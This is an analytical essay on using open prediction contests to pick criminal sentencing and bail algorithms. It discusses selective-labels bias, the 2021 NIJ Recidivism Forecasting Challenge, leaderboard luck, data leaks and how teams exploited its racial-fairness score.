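Fagan and Levmore give an example from trademark law. The owner of Holiday Inn sues a chain called Holiday Hotels, arguing that the name confuses customers. Each side can have a computer compare the two logos pixel by pixel, and both will get nearly the same similarity score. But the score does not measure whether customers are confused, and a court that wants to stop the confusion cannot first let both names circulate for years to find out. The parties instead hire marketing experts to survey people, and the court must assume that the answers match what real customers would have thought. A survey is more credible if its respondents resemble likely customers. Surveying more people would not make the respondents more representative, nor would it prevent a party from commissioning several surveys and showing the court only the most favorable one.

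### The bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with missing outcomes in bail decisions. They used several hundred thousand decisions from New York City, where the law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court. They trained an algorithm on the defendants judges released, then used it to rank defendants by risk and simulated jailing the riskiest.

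These simulations produced the results that Fagan and Levmore cite, up to 24.7 percent less crime or 41.9 percent less jailing. "Crime" there meant failing to appear in court, but other kinds of crime, including violent crime, also fell.

These simulations release some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from released defendants with similar records. They also used a check that doesn't need that estimate. It relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges being stricter than others.

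Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Defendants were assigned to the judges at random, so the two groups of 100 should be alike. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are known, and removes the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm's selection was better than the strict judge's, and the researcher did not have to guess how anyone would have behaved.

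This check can show whom to jail beyond the ten defendants the lenient judge jailed, but not which of those ten were safe to release. The evidence that an algorithm can better choose whom to jail is therefore stronger than the evidence for the full 41.9 percent reduction, which depends partly on the estimates. Fagan and Levmore say the approach partly avoids the problem of missing outcomes but does not account for changing circumstances, such as new medicines or training courses that make high-risk defendants less dangerous.

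### Why withheld data cannot fill the gap

The lockbox contains cases from the same records as the training data, so the same people are missing from both. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains more generally that cases with known outcomes are not a random sample when human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A lockbox can therefore expose overfitting, but it cannot test an algorithm on prisoners who were not released.

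The contest could barely detect errors about a group that judges rarely release, as an invented example shows. Suppose judges consider 1,000 tall defendants and 9,000 others, and release ten of the tall ones and 6,000 of the rest. If the state puts half of the released cases in the lockbox, about five of the 3,005 cases there involve tall defendants. An algorithm that is wrong about every tall person loses less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy in the contest. If courts used it on all new defendants, a tenth of whom are tall, it could be wrong about one defendant in ten. The five may also be unlike other tall defendants, since a judge who fears tall people probably had a special reason to release them.

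Fagan and Levmore recognize that good theory matters more than the amount of data here, but they still expect competition to help. Competition can bring in people with better theories, but the sponsor cannot use the lockbox to determine whose theory about the missing people is right. Two contestants could make opposite assumptions about tall defendants and get almost the same score.

Releasing some prisoners at random would be the surest way to fill in the missing outcomes. Fagan and Levmore cite a proposal for random experiments in law, but they accept weaker data rather than do this to prisoners. A milder remedy is to draw more of the test cases from lenient judges, who leave fewer outcomes unobserved.

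Inconsistent decisions can help for the same reason. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) uses a model of hiring to show that an algorithm can remove the biases of past résumé screeners only if their decisions were inconsistent enough. A screener who sometimes accepts the kind of applicant he usually rejects produces evidence about how such people perform. If every screener always rejects them, the algorithm will repeat the bias or make it worse. Fagan and Levmore's divided admissions plan could therefore have a benefit that Fagan and Levmore do not mention. The people who fill the other 40 percent of the class would admit some students whom the algorithm would have rejected, and the university could later compare those students' grades with the algorithm's predictions.

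In sentencing, Fagan and Levmore rely on the judge to consider characteristics missing from the data, which a defendant can point out. Later evidence from bail decisions suggests that this safeguard is weak. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used methods that allow for unobserved outcomes to study judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random choices.

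## Would a contest be fair and accountable?

Fagan and Levmore use "fair" to mean both that competitors face an equal test and that the result is fair to the defendant, including one who cannot pay an expert. An open contest does reasonably well on both counts. They suggest that such contests are in the spirit of the rule that the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Neither sense of "fair" covers racial bias, which they discuss mostly in footnotes.

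### Race and proxy variables

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, was biased against Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS rejected the allegation, as Humerick recounts in *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020). Fagan and Levmore cite the ProPublica article and a rejoinder by three researchers, but do not take sides.

Fagan and Levmore expect that an algorithm that openly counted race would invite an equal protection claim, meaning a claim that the state treats people differently because of their race. When they wrote, it was still unsettled whether courts may use an algorithm that counts race indirectly. They thought courts would probably forbid tools that deliberately look for stand-ins for race, but would allow ordinary variables such as employment status, even though unemployment rates differ by race. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity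 in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argues that constitutional doctrine is poorly suited to evaluating the racial effects of these tools. If so, a state could obey the law and still leave much of the problem unaddressed.

A contest's sponsor can forbid contestants to use race and proxy variables, which are other facts correlated with race, such as a home address in a segregated city. Fagan and Levmore cite a 1987 article by Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner, who doubted that such a ban could eliminate racial disparities in sentencing, because removing these variables makes the predictions less accurate.

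Deciding which variables to forbid is also hard. The federal sentencing guidelines rule out race, sex, religion and socioeconomic status, among other things. Wisconsin's courts do not sentence under those guidelines, and in *Loomis* they accepted a tool that took sex into account. Fagan and Levmore think a judge might let a defendant add variables such as church attendance, which is very close to religion.

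Fagan and Levmore expect defendants to use race-linked variables whenever these help them, and they think courts may give defendants more leeway to do so than the state. That leeway would help some defendants more than others. Suppose police rearrest fewer people from a mostly white suburb than from a mostly Black neighborhood nearby. A defendant from the suburb could offer an algorithm that counts his address, while a defendant from the other neighborhood could only leave his out, which would gain him nothing. To avoid widening the gap between them, the sponsor would have to apply the same exclusions to defendants as to everyone else.

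### Should the algorithm be secret?

Fagan and Levmore reject full transparency because it would make retrofitting easy. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg are much more skeptical of secrecy. In articles from 2019 and 2026, they argue that officials and companies often warn that people will "game" a published algorithm, but that this danger justifies secrecy less often than many assume.

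Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behavior that makes someone look more deserving of a favorable decision than he is. Disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only if four conditions hold: the algorithm relies on imperfect signs of what the decision maker wants to know, the disclosure concerns traits that people can change, changing them is worth the effort, and changing them does not make the person more deserving. They give the example of a charity that wants employees devoted to community service. Applicants can easily fake devotion if the charity looks for only ten hours of volunteering. But few people without real devotion would volunteer ten hours a week for five years, so the charity could safely publish a rule that looks for that much.

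This does not fully answer Fagan and Levmore, who worry that people will choose an algorithm's variables, not that they will change their own traits. A defendant cannot make himself taller, so he cannot game a height variable in Cofone and Strandburg's sense. But if he is already tall, he can search the records for a pattern that favors tall people and offer an algorithm that includes it.

But for that search he needs past cases with known outcomes, which the state's formula does not contain. The formula might save him some work, since he could copy it and add his trait, but Fagan and Levmore think he could probably reproduce it from the training data anyway. Testing on cases the defendant has not studied defeats most retrofitting. Fagan and Levmore's argument is therefore a good reason to hide the test data for as long as the state uses them, but a weak reason to hide the winning algorithm.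 Contestants should also keep their entries from one another until the state announces a winner, because Fagan and Levmore want defendants to compete without knowing their rivals' strategies.

Some gaming in Cofone and Strandburg's sense would remain possible. COMPAS relies partly on an interview, so a defendant who knew the weight of each answer could lie, though he could not change his age or criminal record. If he found a steady job because the algorithm counted employment, he might really become less likely to reoffend, which Cofone and Strandburg would count as a benefit of disclosure. They propose disclosing different things to different audiences, so a state might show the weights of the interview questions only to an auditor and publish the rest.

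A prize also weakens the trade secret argument that kept COMPAS hidden. The usual justification for trade secrets is that developers need protection from copying to recover their costs. Cofone and Strandburg reply that such protection is often unnecessary when the public pays for the work. A state that offers a prize could require the winner to publish the algorithm.

Publishing the algorithm's formula would let a defendant's lawyer see whether a mistake in the defendant's file, such as someone else's arrest, had raised his risk score. Loomis wanted to check the information behind his own sentence. A good contest score would not let him do that, because it measures how accurate the algorithm is on average.

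Cofone and Strandburg also want decision makers to publish how often an algorithm errs in each direction and for each social group. Publishing these error rates doesn't help anyone game the algorithm, and if they showed a large disparity, the decision maker would have to justify further secrecy. A contest's sponsor could easily calculate and publish the rates, because it already has the winner's predictions and the true outcomes for every case in the lockbox. But sponsors have reasons to neglect some kinds of error. Cofone and Strandburg point out that police departments that buy crime prediction software complain when it misses a crime, but not when it wrongly flags someone. A state that chose the scoring rule for a sentencing contest might have the same bias.

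### The 2021 Recidivism Forecasting Challenge

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a contest much like the one Fagan and Levmore describe. It used the records of more than 25,000 people whom Georgia had released from prison to parole supervision between 2013 and 2015. The agency randomly assigned 70 percent of them to the training data and 30 percent (7,807 people) to the test data (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*). Contestants received the facts about the people in the test data, but not the outcomes, and submitted a probability that each would reoffend. The first round, with 57 entries, covered the first year after release, and two later rounds covered the second and third years.

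The agency measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person reoffended, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The table compares some entries for men in the first year with simpler forecasts.

| Forecast for men, year 1 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 percent for everyone | 0.250 |
| The average rate for men | 0.215 |
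| Average rates by sex, race and age group | 0.210 |
| Fourth-best small team | 0.192 |
| Best entry | 0.190 |

The best entry had about 24 percent less error than forecasting a 50 percent chance of reoffending for everyone, but that is a poor forecast when only 31 percent of the men reoffended. It had about 10 percent less error than the best demographic averages. White and colleagues did not compare the entries with the predictions of judges or parole officers, so we cannot tell whether the winner would meet Fagan and Levmore's condition that an algorithm must beat judges.

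The results do support Fagan and Levmore's hope that an open contest would help people with few resources. Small teams of up to ten people did nearly as well as large businesses. The best small team scored 0.1916 for men in the first year, against 0.1900 for the best large business (lower is better). But the only student entry in that round scored 0.389, much worse than predicting 50 percent for everyone.

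Unlike Fagan and Levmore's proposal, the contest was a research competition about parole supervision, and the agency did not use it to choose a sentencing algorithm. Everyone in the data had already left prison. "Reoffending" meant an arrest for any new felony or misdemeanor, whereas Fagan and Levmore's example counts only felonies, over five years. Arrests also depend on what the police do. If police arrest Black parolees more readily than white ones for the same conduct, the extra arrests are in both the training and test data, and a contestant who predicts them gets a better score. Some winners later said the data might carry biases from earlier stages of the criminal process, according to White, Rief and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*.

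### Winning by luck

The four best small teams in the first round had Brier scores of 0.1916, 0.1919, 0.1920 and 0.1922 for men. Andrew Wheeler, a member of another winning team, estimated how much of this ranking was luck in *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*. He trained two ordinary models on 1,000 random divisions of the Georgia data. Each model's score typically varied by about 0.002 between divisions. The two scores mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.9, so the difference between them varied less, by about 0.0009, which is still three times the gap between the first and second teams.

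Wheeler then simulated 1,000 contests among the four teams, using their published scores as averages and adding random variation of this size. The real winner came first in only 43 percent of the contests, and the fourth-placed team in about 10 percent. Four equally good teams would each win about 25 percent. These results depend on how strongly the teams' scores were correlated, which Wheeler inferred from his own two models.

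A state's choice among four nearly equal algorithms hardly affects average accuracy, but it may matter a great deal to one defendant. Porter and Mohler (2022) report in *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA* that they trained their second-round models 200 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Among people with an average forecast above 50 percent, the highest and lowest forecasts for the same person differed on average by more than 7 percentage points for men and 10 for women. A defendant near a cutoff could therefore be classified as high or low risk depending on a random number.

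This gives a defendant an argument that Fagan and Levmore do not consider. Suppose the runner-up algorithm rates him as a low risk, and its contest score is too close to the winner's to show which is better. He can ask why the court should use the winner. Fagan and Levmore's objection to retrofitting does not apply, because the runner-up's developers knew nothing about him. A state could avoid the problem by announcing beforehand that it will average the leading algorithms.

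It could also announce that it will choose the simplest of them. White and colleagues found no practical difference in accuracy among the winning entries, and simpler models did about as well as complex ones. They recommend that agencies consider simpler models whose results people can explain. In this contest, at least, a state would have given up little accuracy by requiring an algorithm that a defendant's lawyer could read.

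### Leaks in the data

Porter and Mohler found that parolees with no entry for the share of days they had worked, or for their number of jobs per year, had never reoffended. There were 534 such people in the training data and 274 in the test data. The missing entries were probably a leak, like the usernames in the pizza contest. Porter and Mohler set the forecasts for these people to zero. The agency had not supplied the employment variables for the test data in the first round, so this could help only in later rounds.

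A rough calculation suggests it was worth using. If a model would otherwise have given each of the 274 people a 20 percent chance of reoffending, setting their forecasts to zero would lower the Brier score for the whole second-round test group by about 0.002. Among large teams, the first- and second-place scores for men in that round differed by only 0.001.

Porter and Mohler also used each parolee's ID number as a measure of time, and it was the sixth most important variable in their best model of one type. A judge would be as suspicious of this as of the number of symbols in a street address. The agency supplied figures for employment and drug tests that were averages over the whole period of supervision. A forecast for the second year could therefore draw on events in the third, which no parole officer could have known about at the time.

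Testing on withheld data does not catch a leak that appears in both sets of records. A model that relies on the leak would fail only in real use, on people whose records were not yet complete. Outsiders can read about the missing entries because the agency required winners to write a paper about their methods. The leak could not be detected from the scores, which is a strong argument for disclosure after the contest. Wheeler would go further and have contestants submit their code, which the sponsor could also test on many different divisions of the data.

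### The fairness score

The agency gave separate prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and racially fair. It calculated a score for each entry, and the highest won:

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap in false positive rates between Black and white parolees)

Among people who did not reoffend, the false positive rate is the share the entry predicted would. A forecast of 50 percent or more counted as a prediction of reoffending. An entry with a Brier score of 0.19 and a gap of 0.02 would score 0.81 × 0.98, or about 0.79. The agency chose false positives because a false positive may lead parole officers to supervise someone too closely, which research has linked to worse outcomes.

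Porter and Mohler noticed that an entry with no forecasts of 50 percent or more would have no false positives, and so no gap. They lowered every woman's forecast above the cutoff to just below it, and did the same for men in the third round. Their entry placed first in the agency's racial bias category for women in the first year, with a score of 0.8446, which is 1 minus its Brier score of 0.1554. Circo and Wheeler (2025), in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, report that their team did the same, and call the solution "trivial." It made their forecasts only slightly less accurate. Wheeler estimates that it raised their Brier scores in the first round by 0.001 to 0.002.

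The capped forecasts would be fairer only for an agency that used the same cutoff. Porter and Mohler later tested an ordinary linear model at three cutoffs, with these results.

| Cutoff | False positive rate, Black parolees | False positive rate, white parolees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.354 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 0.3, close to the overall rate of reoffending, the model wrongly flagged almost half of the Black parolees who did not reoffend and about a third of the white ones. This gap of 13 percentage points is much larger than the difference in first-year arrest rates in the training data, which were 31 percent for Black parolees and 28 percent for white parolees. Capping the forecasts just below 0.5 would not change the gap, because every forecast above 0.3 would still be above 0.3.

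Porter and Mohler also tested an adjusted version of the model that reduced the gap at the 0.3 cutoff to 0.015 with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjustment lowered the false positive rate for Black parolees and left the rate for white parolees unchanged, which suggests that it treated the two groups differently. A state that used such an adjustment could face the equal protection claim that Fagan and Levmore expect against algorithms that use race.

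The score also penalizes only differences in how often an algorithm wrongly flags people in the two groups, so an entry that flagged 40 percent of harmless people in both would receive no penalty. It doesn't cover Hispanic, Asian or Native American parolees, because the agency had removed them from the data. There were so few of them that contestants might have been able to identify individuals. A state that published its prison records for an open contest would face the same conflict between protecting people's privacy and checking how the algorithm treats them.

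A sentencing contest would need a more careful rule, since a false positive could mean years in prison instead of extra meetings with a parole officer. The state would have to decide which risk levels would affect sentences before it could measure false positives at those levels. COMPAS rates risk from one to ten, so there could be several cutoffs, and if a contestant eliminated the racial gap in false positives at one cutoff, it might remain at the others.
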